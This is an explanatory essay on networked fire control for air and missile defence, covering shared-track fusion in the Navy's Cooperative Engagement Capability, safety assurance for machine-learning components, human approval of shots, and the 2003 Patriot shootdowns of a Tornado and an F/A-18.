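# AI-enabled collaborative fire control and its safety assurance

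## What networked fire control is and where machine learning enters

Fire control is the chain of steps from detecting a target to guiding a weapon to it. Traditionally, a warship or missile battery did all of this alone, with its own radar, crew and missiles. Collaborative fire control spreads the chain over several units. For example, a ship may fire at an aircraft that only another ship's radar is following, or software may choose which of several launchers should take which target. The US Army and Navy already operate such networks, mostly for defence against aircraft and missiles. Armed forces and their suppliers are now adding machine learning, which is software trained on examples instead of programmed with hand-written rules, to some of the steps.

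A network can spread one unit's mistake to others, which engineers call failure propagation. If a lone battery labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, probably only that battery will act on the label, but on a network the label reaches every unit that relies on it. The opposite mistake spreads in the same way, so a missile labeled as friendly may get past several units that could each have stopped it.

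### One engagement, step by step

Because the earth curves, a coastal radar near sea level may not detect an object flying low over the sea until it is about 30 kilometres away. An object approaching at 250 metres per second would reach the radar two minutes later.

Detection gives the crew a measurement, an echo at some range and bearing, which might also come from a bird or a wave. Tracking turns a series of measurements into a track, the system's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. The system usually predicts where the object should be at the next sweep, looks for an echo near that spot, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference between the predicted and measured positions. When a second sensor reports as well, software has to work out whether both reports concern the same object. This step, called track correlation, is the error-prone part of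 sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one set of tracks. Errors can split one aircraft into two tracks or merge two aircraft into one, and after a merge the identity of one aircraft may be assigned to the other.

Identification draws on several kinds of weak evidence, such as speed, height and route. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the transponder may be off, broken or loaded with the wrong code, and civil aircraft do not carry the military codes. Ships, aircraft and ground units also share tracks and their own positions over Link 16, a military data link, so the crew can separately check an unknown track against the positions that friendly fighters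 report. This check fails if a fighter has dropped off the link or if software ties its report to the wrong track.

The crew or its software then ranks the threats by what each could hit and how soon, and assigns weapons to them. With many targets and few missiles, this weapon-target assignment becomes an optimisation problem. Someone with engagement authority, the right to order or permit a weapon to fire, authorises the shot. After launch, a computer calculates where the missile and target should meet and, for many types of missile, sends corrections in flight. Some missiles also need a radar to illuminate the target in the last seconds. Finally, the crew uses its sensors to assess whether the target is gone or a second missile is needed.

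*Future Integrated Fire Control* (Young, 2005), a concept paper by a system architect at the contractor Northrop Grumman, gives a similar list. It adds a separate step for obtaining data of "fire control quality", meaning data accurate and frequent enough to support the launch decision and the guidance. A track can be good enough to warn a crew but much too coarse to steer a missile, so the tracks shared over a network are not necessarily good enough for a unit to fire on.

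### From the closed battery to the network

A traditional battery of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system is self-contained. According to Portal Obronny's *Pierwsza operacyjna bateria Patriot z IBCS w US Army*, its single radar covers one sector rather than the full circle and passes data to a fire-control station, which commands only that battery's launchers. Volný's *Čip velký jako nehet řídí americkou protiraketovou obranu* describes the battery as blind when its radar cannot pick up a target, even if another sensor nearby has a perfect view.

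The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) shares data from every connected radar across the whole network and lets a crew assign a target to any connected launcher. In a development test in November 2022, a Patriot missile intercepted a cruise-missile-class target with no Patriot radar in the network. On 18 November 2026, a battery stationed in South Korea became the first operational US Patriot battery certified on the system. Portal Obronny points out that IBCS improves how the missile is used, not the missile itself. Success now also depends on the quality of the shared tracks and on whether the network is up.

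Sharing comes in degrees, and Young distinguishes six forms:

- Precision cue: a remote unit passes on where to look, and the local radar finds the target itself.
- Launch on remote: the firing unit launches on remote data, but its own radar must pick up the target afterwards to guide the missile.
- Engage on remote: remote data can support the whole engagement, from launch to intercept. (A variant uses a composite track, built from several units' measurements.)
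- Forward pass: another unit takes over control of the missile in flight.
- Remote fire: a unit elsewhere makes the launch decision.
- Preferred shooter determination: software compares the weapons of the whole group and picks the one with the best shot. This can go together with any of the other forms.

The most important difference for safety seems to be between launch on remote and engage on remote. In launch on remote, the firing unit still has to find the target with its own radar, so it has some chance of noticing that nothing is where the network reported it. Engage on remote removes that chance. The local check is limited, though, because finding an object at the expected position confirms the position but gives very little evidence of whose aircraft it is.

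The reasons for sharing are strong. The coastal radar gives two minutes' warning of the low-flying object, whereas an airborne radar reporting it at 150 kilometres would give ten. Young lists the benefits as earlier launch, a reach limited by the missile's range instead of the local radar's, better interception angles, and fewer redundant shots. Avoiding redundant shots has become more pressing. In War on the Rocks' *The New Era of Air and Missile Defense*, a Northrop Grumman executive argues that defenders in the recent war with Iran used up high-end interceptors at rates they could hardly have sustained in a long campaign. The executive discloses that the company is the prime contractor for IBCS. Young worked there too, so both of these cases for sharing come from the firm that sells the network, although the geometric benefits don't depend on who describes them.

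If a central node chooses which unit fires, it must collect every unit's data and send orders back, and Young thought this delay seriously reduced the time available to respond to missiles. The paper instead proposes giving every unit identical algorithms and identical data, so that all of them compute the same answer about who should fire. If one report reaches a ship a second late, the data no longer match, and ship A may compute that ship B has the best shot while B computes that A has it, so neither fires. A mismatch may also lead each ship to compute that it has the best shot itself, so both fire. Young recognized this problem and proposed that units compare their results and correct discrepancies, which uses some of the time the scheme was meant to save.

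### Automation is not machine learning

This 2005 scheme does not require machine learning, even in its last stage, where software would task sensors and weapons by itself. Planners write the rule sets before deployment, fixing the priorities, identification parameters and decision logic. A step is automated if a machine carries it out without a person, whether the machine's rule was written by hand or learned from data. A system can fire automatically on handwritten rules, and a learned classifier may be used only for advice.

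An engineer can read a handwritten rule (say, that anything descending faster than a certain speed counts as a missile) and trace a wrong shot back to it. A trained neural network has no such rule to read, so testers have to infer its behaviour from samples. Handwritten rules can still be unsafe. The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 applied rules of this kind. Those shootdowns, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a US Navy fighter in 2024, provide a good deal of evidence about the fire-control chain to which learned components are now being added, but not about how those components fail.

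It is hard to tell where machine learning is used, because public documents seldom state which algorithm runs at which step and suppliers use "AI" for both optimisation and learning. The table shows roughly where it is used as of late 2026.

| Step | Conventional form | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Signal thresholds, predict-and-correct filters | Wanted for crowded scenes |
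| Correlate | Distance tests between tracks | Wanted, and under trial |
| Identify | IFF replies, rules on speed and route | In development and under trial |
| Rank threats, assign a weapon | Priority rules, optimisation | Under trial as advice to operators |
| Authorise | A person, or preset rules under supervision | A question of policy more than of algorithms |
| Guide | Control equations | Little public sign of it |
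| Assess | Comparing tracks before and after intercept | Little public sign of it |

The evidence behind the middle rows varies in quality. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a request to industry for software that would fuse radar, video and satellite data and issue alerts with a confidence score. According to the request, existing tools have difficulty telling closely spaced objects apart. The request is evidence of a need, but it doesn't show that a product exists. It also allows up to five seconds between the arrival of data and the display of a result. An object moving at two kilometres per second covers ten kilometres in that time, so such a tool would suit warning and ranking much better than guidance.

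In *Industry Pursues AI for Golden Dome Homeland Defense* (Osborn, 2025), an executive of the manufacturer Elbit America says the company's weapon-assignment software suggests to the operator which weapon to use, based on its training. Elbit sponsored the series in which the article appeared, so I would give it no more weight than an advertisement.

Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* reports that the company also wants to improve the AI aspects of the network itself, IBCS.

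### Approving a shot and stopping one

Forms of human control can be distinguished by what happens if the operator does nothing. A system that needs a person to approve each shot, usually called "human in the loop", does not fire, while one that a person can only stop, usually called "human on the loop", does. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these to two categories in the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can step in and end the engagement.

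The two arrangements behave differently in a degraded mode, when some sensors, links or functions are lost or unreliable. If the link between operator and launcher fails, a system that needs approval to fire stops firing. A system that fires unless vetoed continues unsupervised, unless its designers made it stop when the link is lost. Which outcome is worse depends on what is in the air at the time.

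Approval can also become cursory. If twenty objects arrive in the two minutes that the coastal crew had for one, the operator has six seconds for each, which is probably too little time for much judgement.

US policy does not require human approval of every shot. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the human-in-the-loop requirement officials often cite does not exist. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it exempts operator-supervised systems, including networked ones, from its special senior review when they defend bases and ships against saturation attacks. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that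 a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, since the doctrine describes future systems and the official was describing present practice.

A weapon's hardware does not determine how autonomous it is either. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker has marketed with an operator on the loop, although operators reportedly still make the final decision on each target. The same article warns that autonomy may come to reside in a network of connected platforms rather than in any single weapon. This is a concern for fire control because an operator may approve every shot but choose only among targets proposed by software on another unit.

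### What safety assurance has to show

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard is acceptable safety because a launcher that never fired would avoid all friendly fire but fail its mission. The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. It lists human error, jamming, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure, along with faulty code. Assurance therefore has to address hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, even when no component has broken.

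Suppose two radars each pass their tests with an alignment error of at most 0.2 degrees. At 150 kilometres, an error of 0.2 degrees shifts a target's measured position by about 520 metres. If both radars are off by that much in opposite directions, they place the same aircraft at points more than a kilometre apart, and correlation software may treat it as two aircraft. Testing either radar alone would not reveal the problem, because each meets its specification.

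Agreement between units can mislead too. If two units each independently misidentify one aircraft in 100, both will be wrong about the same aircraft once in 10,000. But if the second unit copies the first unit's identification over a data link, both will be wrong once in 100, even though the commander appears to have two independent identifications.

Five types of sensor can join a network in 31 different mixes, and pairing each mix with one of four launcher types gives 124 configurations, not counting those with a cut link. Volný reports that in 2024 the Pentagon's test office expected each expansion of IBCS to need new tests and fresh validation of the simulation models. The software also receives quarterly updates. Learned components add another difficulty, because an error rate measured on one radar's data may not hold for another radar with different noise and resolution.

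The Department of Defense requires monitoring for changes that call for more testing, and tests that include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but practice looks less consistent. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

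There is also pressure to reuse safety evidence. A September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, forbids the services to repeat a safety review of the same system and use case unless a material change creates new risk. There is a good argument for this, since a second review of an unchanged launcher would reveal little and delay can get people killed when drones are attacking. But the rule depends on reviewers recognising which changes are material. A launcher that starts taking tracks from an unfamiliar radar is still the same launcher on paper, but its old test results do not cover the way it now gets its targets.

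## The Cooperative Engagement Capability and the shared track

In the 1990s, the US Navy began to connect the radars of a whole carrier battle group, and old weapons had to use tracks from unfamiliar radars. The network, called the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), lets a ship fire at a target that only another ship or aircraft has detected. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory conceived it in the early 1970s. By 2018, more than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine Corps land units carried it, according to a note in the reprint of Bath's *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (2002). The tracking software used statistical filters and handwritten rules, not machine learning. Its faults still matter for learned systems, because a learned component in such a network would take its inputs from the same shared tracks.

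### One picture, computed on every ship

Each CEC unit sends its radars' measurements of range, bearing and elevation to every other unit over a dedicated microwave link, before any software has smoothed them into a track. A processor on each ship converts the incoming measurements to local coordinates, matches each one to a track, and updates that track, giving more weight to the more accurate radars. The result is a composite track. All the ships run the same algorithms on the same data and should arrive at the same picture, and none holds a master copy. Young later wanted to extend this principle to the choice of shooter.

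This only works if every unit has the same data. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article by the laboratory's staff, describes caesium clocks that keep the units synchronised to within microseconds, and software that automatically reroutes data around a broken link. If one ship's radar loses a target behind a headland, the system continues the track using the other ships' measurements.

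The units also share identification data. Replies to IFF queries enter the composite track alongside the radar measurements. An operator on one designated ship can also set identification rules that every unit applies. These rules can use, for example, an object's speed and its position relative to borders and airways. Shared rules should keep two ships from labelling the same aircraft differently, but a badly chosen rule will mislabel that aircraft on every ship.

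A ship can engage on remote when the composite track is accurate and recent enough. The laboratory's staff called this essentially transparent to the operators, meaning that a remote engagement runs like a local one. Operators can display which sensors contribute to a track, but the engagement runs the same whether or not they do.

### Why the Navy shared measurements

Unlike CEC, Link 16 and its predecessor Link 11 have the units agree which of them has the best track of an object, and only that unit reports it. Every other unit then has to work out whether its own track and the reported one are of the same object, and choose between them. Bath, who led the group that developed CEC's tracking algorithms, wrote that combining incomplete pictures over these links caused considerable confusion, including dangerous misidentifications.

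A finished track also contains less information than the measurements behind it. Suppose two ships each have a radar that measures an aircraft every two seconds. If the aircraft turns at 2 g, it will be about 40 metres away from a straight-line prediction after two seconds, but only about 10 metres away after one. If the ships pool their measurements and their sweeps alternate, they get an update every second, which cuts this lag to a quarter. If each ship instead smooths its own data first and sends the finished track, both tracks lag by the full amount in the same direction, and averaging them does not reduce the lag. Averaging still reduces the random error, so for an object that hardly manoeuvres, such as a piece of a ballistic missile in space, Bath found the two methods about equally accurate.

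Finished tracks also take a lot of data to send if the recipient needs to know how accurate they are. In Bath's example, a measurement with its uncertainties takes 6 numbers, while a full track takes 33. Link 11 and Link 16 keep their messages short by reducing the uncertainty to a single coarse index.

Sharing measurements requires a very good radio link. Bath estimated that message losses had to be kept to between 0.1 and 1 per cent to prevent the radios from limiting tracking quality, and many military links of the time lost more. Delay also makes tracking less accurate. If the network updates a track every 12 seconds instead of every 2, a user may have to extrapolate it for 14 seconds. The region where the target might be is then three to five times as large as after a 2-second extrapolation, depending on the radar's accuracy.

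### Counting the same data twice

An estimate of position comes with a variance, the average squared error. Take two radars that each estimate an aircraft's position along one axis with a variance of 100 square metres, or a typical error of 10 metres. If their errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. The inverse variances add up, so the variance of the combined estimate is

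1 / (1/100 + 1/100) = 50 square metres.

The typical error falls to about 7 metres, because one radar's error often partly cancels the other's.

Now suppose that the second estimate is a copy of the first. Ship A sends its finished track to ship B, B passes it on under a new track number, and A's software fuses the returned track with the original. Averaging two identical estimates changes nothing, so the true variance is still 100, but the formula gives 50. More generally, when two estimates of variance 100 have errors with correlation ρ, their average has a variance of 50(1 + ρ). This is 50 for independent errors, 75 for a correlation of one half and 100 for identical errors, but software that assumes independence reports 50 in every case.

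The estimated position is no worse than before, but its stated accuracy is wrong, and the tracker uses that accuracy to decide which measurements to accept. The trackers Bath describes draw a region around the predicted position that should contain the target 99 per cent of the time, so it extends about 2.6 times the typical error in each direction. With a reported error of 7 metres, the region extends 18 metres each way. The true typical error is 10 metres, so the region contains the target only about 93 per cent of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. With four copies of the same data, the region shrinks to 13 metres each way and contains the target about 81 per cent of the time. Genuine measurements of the aircraft may then fall outside the region and start a second track.

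Overconfidence also reduces the influence of any new sensor. A third radar, independent and with a variance of 100, should get half the weight. If the software assigns the existing track a variance of 50, it gives the new radar only a third of the weight. The combined estimate then has a true variance of about 56, slightly worse than the 50 that correct weighting would give, but the software calculates it as 33.

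Sharing measurements makes double counting easier to avoid, because each unit can count each measurement once. Bath notes that designs that smooth the data before sending and again on receipt must keep the inputs to the second stage statistically independent, either by smoothing separate batches of measurements or by removing the correlation mathematically. CEC's protection against double counting probably does not extend beyond its network. CEC passes composite tracks to Links 11 and 16, and the same observations could come back from those links looking like a separate report.

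Some errors are common to several radars from the start. If a ship's navigation system places it 50 metres too far north, two radars on that ship will both place an aircraft 50 metres too far north, and averaging their measurements cannot remove the error.

### Duplicates, swaps and misaligned radars

A radar echo carries little information about which aircraft produced it, so software groups echoes mostly by position. When two aircraft fly close together, the software can assign each one's echoes to the other's track, and each track then follows the wrong aircraft. Suppose a crew has labelled track 1 friendly and track 2 hostile before the swap. A missile fired at track 2 now flies to the friendly aircraft, and nobody fires at the hostile one because its track is labelled friendly.

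Engineers can make swaps rarer by accepting an echo only if it lies very close to the expected path. But if the test is too strict, it splits one aircraft's echoes between two tracks. Bath considers such duplicates less serious than swaps, but they can lead to two salvos at one target. They also erode the crew's trust in the display when operators know from another source that only one aircraft is there. Engineers who train a neural network to do the correlation will face the same trade-off.

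A composite track can reduce both errors. An airborne early-warning radar may measure a target's position so rarely that another aircraft enters the region of uncertainty between measurements. If the software compares the radar's echoes with a track that also contains frequent measurements from a ship's fire-control radar, the region is much smaller, and Bath estimates that swaps can become at least ten times rarer.

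All units share the errors that remain. Because they use common track numbers, if the composite tracks of a friendly and a hostile aircraft swap, every ship will label the hostile aircraft as friendly. A second crew checking its own composite picture will see the same label, because its processor ran the same calculation on the same radar echoes. Only a separate source, such as a track built from one ship's radar alone or a call to the pilot, has much chance of exposing the mistake.

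False tracks from waves or terrain accumulate similarly. If each of ten ships produces two false tracks an hour, every crew on the network sees twenty an hour. The laboratory's staff found that a rate one ship could tolerate was often too high for a network, and they added more filtering to CEC's processors.

Before a unit can use remote measurements, it has to align them with its own coordinates by comparing them with local measurements, a process the Navy calls gridlock. A good radar can measure range to about 6 metres but is far less precise across the line of sight, so the region of uncertainty around each measurement is thin and wide. When two radars observe a target from different directions, these regions cross, and the overlap can be a tenth of the size of either region or smaller. If one radar is misaligned, the software may compute a very precise position in the wrong place, and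 every unit that uses the composite track then has the same error.

This weakens the case for sharing measurements. A single radar's track is at least consistent with itself, and Bath concluded that when alignment errors are large and the target is steadily visible, it is better to build separate tracks and then correlate them. Sharing measurements is better when targets fade in and out and the radars are well aligned, so a designer who chooses it is also relying on gridlock to align them.

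### What the network adds to defence

CEC has good test results in its favour. In early 1994, five ships built a composite picture in the crowded airspace off Virginia, with an aircraft relaying data. They kept track of targets behind heavy jamming because they viewed them from different positions. In June, near Puerto Rico, the ships fired at drones that in most scenarios flew just above the sea, with jamming aircraft screening some of them. For the first engagement on remote data, the testers chose an easy, high-altitude drone and kept the firing cruiser's own radar data out of the network. Much harder targets followed, and the laboratory's staff reported that the missiles came within lethal range in almost all cases.

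In a later exercise, one cruiser detected a ballistic missile target just after launch, and its data enabled the other ships' radars to find the target within seconds. The ships together held a single track until the target hit the water. *Mountain Top* (1997) describes further trials of defence against cruise missiles beyond the horizon, where a ship's own radar cannot detect them.

The laboratory was reporting on its own design, but after tests in 2001 the Navy's operational testers judged the shipboard system effective and suitable without conditions. Grant (2002), who had managed the programme at the laboratory, called this unusual for a system of such size. *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control* also describes a four-hour stress test in February 2001, in which eleven units handled 800 to 1,000 tracks over an area of 700 by 800 nautical miles.

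The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, agreed that the system was effective and suitable. Its annual review for fiscal 2004, *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, called the tracking data generally excellent but found that combining them with Links 11 and 16 degraded the picture on the operators' screens. A crew could therefore see a worse picture than the network had computed.

### The two cruisers that stayed behind

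The Navy had been struggling with integration for years by then. Following guidance from Congress, it certified an initial operational capability for CEC in late 1996. In 1998 it kept two of the first cruisers to carry the system, USS Hue City and USS Vicksburg, from deploying with a battle group. (They belonged to the same class as USS Gettysburg, which shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024.)

Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998) reports that the Navy had spent $10 million upgrading the ships' computers, but these did not work together properly, and the cruisers had limited ability to launch weapons. It quotes Richard Price, an analyst at the congressional watchdog GAO, who blamed the mixture of old and new systems, each with its own software and databases from different suppliers. The Navy delayed its decision on full-rate production and moved the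 operational evaluation from fiscal 1998 to fiscal 2000, though it did not take place until 2001.

Two cruisers with the same Aegis combat system had taken part in the successful firings of 1994. That success did not carry over to Hue City and Vicksburg, presumably because their upgraded computers were a combination nobody had tested at sea.

Other ships had related problems. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2001), the Navy had introduced and upgraded the combat systems of its ship classes at different times, and the systems ran different programs to identify and manage air tracks. For years, operators had worked around the discrepancies, partly by shouting warnings to one another across the consoles. In August 1998 the Chief of Naval Operations ordered every battle group to have its combat systems certified as working together before deployment.

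### Testing a battle group on land

The Navy could seldom spare the ships, crews and ranges needed to test every combination at sea, so it linked its laboratories into a network called the Distributed Engineering Plant. The U.S. Naval Institute (1999) describes the network's first trial, six weeks of tests in early 1999 for the John F. Kennedy carrier battle group. Eight sites took part, with several versions of Aegis and the older systems used on carriers and frigates. The Navy planned to add CEC for the next group, the Dwight D. Eisenhower's.

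*The Navy Distributed Engineering Plant (DEP) Bottom Up Review* (Foster, Flory and colleagues, 2009) describes how a test runs. A control centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, feeds the same scripted air attack to every site simultaneously. Real combat systems, usually four or five, respond to simulated radar inputs and exchange tracks over simulated versions of Link 11, Link 16 and CEC. Analysts then examine the recordings for problems in how the systems work together. Developers can also test unfinished software with the rest of the battle group while faults are still relatively cheap to fix.

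By March 2001, nine battle groups had gone through formal tests. The tests revealed mismatches among IFF systems and procedures, problems with data links and their controllers, and algorithms that supported only particular versions of a combat system.

Finding the faults was easier than getting them fixed. The Navy had long treated interoperability as a general aim but seldom required it of individual programmes, so it was unclear who should pay for repairs. The Navy also had not settled on a process for making them. The fiscal 2002 budget plan removed all funding for the tests, and after protests the Navy restored enough for a minimal programme limited to air defence. The organisers also planned "difference" tests, which would examine only new or modified elements. Such tests save money but may miss faults that arise between systems, like those on Hue City and Vicksburg.

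The plant could not reproduce all conditions at sea. Simulated links are free of fading and of ducting, in which layers of air bend radio waves along unusual paths. The Naval Institute treats this as an advantage, and it does help engineers trace software faults, because they can repeat a run exactly. But lost messages and patchy detections are among the main causes of bad tracks. If a fault appears only when a few per cent of messages go missing, testers using simulated links will miss it unless they program the losses in. The engineers therefore checked their simulations against the real systems, though such a check covers only the conditions they thought to include.

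Foster and colleagues report that operators had minimal interaction with the combat systems during a run. This isolates the software's behaviour but gives little evidence of whether a crew would notice a duplicate track or distrust a wrong label. The review also found that the committee certifying battle groups sent the plant its test objectives without the underlying requirements, and that some of the resulting analyses did not answer the committee's questions.

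In its fiscal 2003 review, DOT&E concluded that the plant was useful but could not replace tests with enough real ships and aircraft to represent a battle force. Such tests were hard to arrange. The evaluation of CEC's airborne version slipped from fiscal 2002 to fiscal 2004 because the Navy deployed the intended battle group early, and by then the outer missile range at Puerto Rico had closed.

Testers kept finding problems at sea. In 2004 the airborne version still had deficiencies that testers had found on ships in 2001, although DOT&E reported a year later that the Navy had corrected or reduced most of them. In 2008 DOT&E rated the shipboard system effective, but expected deficiencies in tracking and engagement to continue until the Navy had better software for track correlation. In 2013 DOT&E judged the version for the E-2D, a new early-warning aircraft, suitable but not operationally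 effective.

In 2016 DOT&E reported that under certain conditions some messages were not reaching every unit, leaving ships with inconsistent pictures that could affect fire control. A crew that sees only its own display may be unable to tell that a message is missing.

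## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber while relying on little more than its own display. The battery lacked a data link that might have exposed the mistake. Ten days later, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 fighter after two batteries and their command centre exchanged reports and agreed that the aircraft was a missile. The links between the units tracking the F/A-18 made their mistake more convincing. The two shootdowns killed three aircrew.

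Neither shootdown involved machine learning, although the AI Incident Database, a public archive, lists the F/A-18 case.

### A Tornado taken for a missile

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft.

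The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the engagement. The Tornado was returning from Iraq at night and had begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The battery's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending jet met them. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, got no reply to an IFF query, and fired in accordance with their rules of engagement. The missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet.

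British investigators concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit display might not have shown. Ground crew had successfully checked Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, before the engines started. But investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission, so it may have flown to Iraq and back without anyone noticing the fault.

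The battery could query Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, explains that a battery normally receives such set-up data over a link from its battalion headquarters. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The investigators counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled both modes. Without the link, the crew also lacked the wider air picture, which the investigators thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

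The missing IFF reply was also weaker confirmation than it may have seemed, because Patriot's software already used the lack of a reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile. A crew that saw the missile symbol and then took the missing reply as further evidence would have been counting the same fact twice.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of operator performance in the two shootdowns. The longer figure may run from the track's first appearance and the shorter one from its classification as a missile, but neither source explains its figure. The British investigators believed waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the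 software would have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms.

### The order to bring launchers to ready

Patriot needs an operator's approval for each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look at each target. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that a battery could then stay in automatic mode without firing, because the system could not engage until a launcher returned to ready status.

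The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings on the shootdown of 2 April. Two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq when a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile. The battery notified the command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

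Hawley attributes the ballistic-missile track to radar interference. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode and the false track counted as a valid target, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor, a PAC-3, used its own seeker in the last part of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker homed in on the F/A-18.

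On this account, the accident resulted from the combination of the false track, the automatic mode and the ambiguous order, and would not have happened if any of them had been absent. Patriot crews had seen many false tracks without firing at them. Even in automatic mode, the system could not fire a launcher on standby, and bringing launchers to ready would have been harmless without a target on the screen. In semi-automatic mode, an operator would still have had to approve the shot after the same order, although a crew so sure of its target might well have done so.

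The standby rule was a sensible precaution. But when automatic mode was on and the system had already classified a target as a missile, the rule turned the order to bring a launcher to ready from a preparatory step into the decision to fire.

The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it appeared. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft could generate false ballistic-missile tracks. If that happened here, the second radar helped create the false track rather than independently confirming it. It would also be less surprising that the interceptor found a real aircraft nearby, since the radars would have been following one.

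Parts of the sequence remain uncertain. Central Command's summary says the command centre ordered the launch, whereas Hawley describes an order to prepare. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for the Texas television station CBS 11, supports Hawley's version. Its sources said the order to bring up the launchers triggered an automatic launch of two missiles. They also said none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which would make an exact reconstruction nearly impossible.

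Much of this comes from unnamed sources, but the CBS team was with the battalion before the invasion and saw false missile tracks on its screens. In one incident, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. An internal Army report that Riggs quotes found that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, but that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

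A third battery, about 100 miles to the south, reportedly came close to shooting down the other F/A-18, which had also begun to appear on the battery's screen as a ballistic missile. Despite orders to launch, its officers held their fire and examined the flight data. The crew near the front could have called up similar data to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone had checked.

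### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls in its review of Patriot's performance:

- Identification: Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The reviewers were puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix.
- Situational awareness: Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft did not share and correlate tracks as well as people tended to assume. A battery could be "very much alone".
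- Operation: Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, and were a poor match for the conditions of this war.

In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine. The reviewers counted eight intercepts as successes and the ninth as a probable success. They estimated that the 60 or so deployed Patriot fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could be expected.

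Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software labels one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile and recognises every real missile. The expected number of false alarms is

41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1.

The crews would then see about 13 missile alarms, nine real and four false. The software would have handled 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly, yet nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would still have produced about four false alarms, but less than half a per cent of all alarms would have been false. To judge how far to trust an alarm, a crew therefore needs to know roughly how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky, as well as the software's error rate.

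An estimate of one error per 10,000 sorties may be too optimistic when many radars observe each sortie. If ten units observed each sortie, and each independently made one error per 10,000 observations, the 410,000 observations would produce about 41 false alarms. More than four in five alarms would be false. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, though many of these apparently did not correspond to any aircraft.

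An independent second check that cleared nine in ten mislabelled aircraft would cut the expected false alarms from 4.1 to 0.4. IFF could not serve as this check for aircraft labelled as anti-radiation missiles, because the software had already taken IFF into account when labelling them. Most of the mislabelled aircraft would be ones that had failed to answer IFF, so querying them again would clear few.

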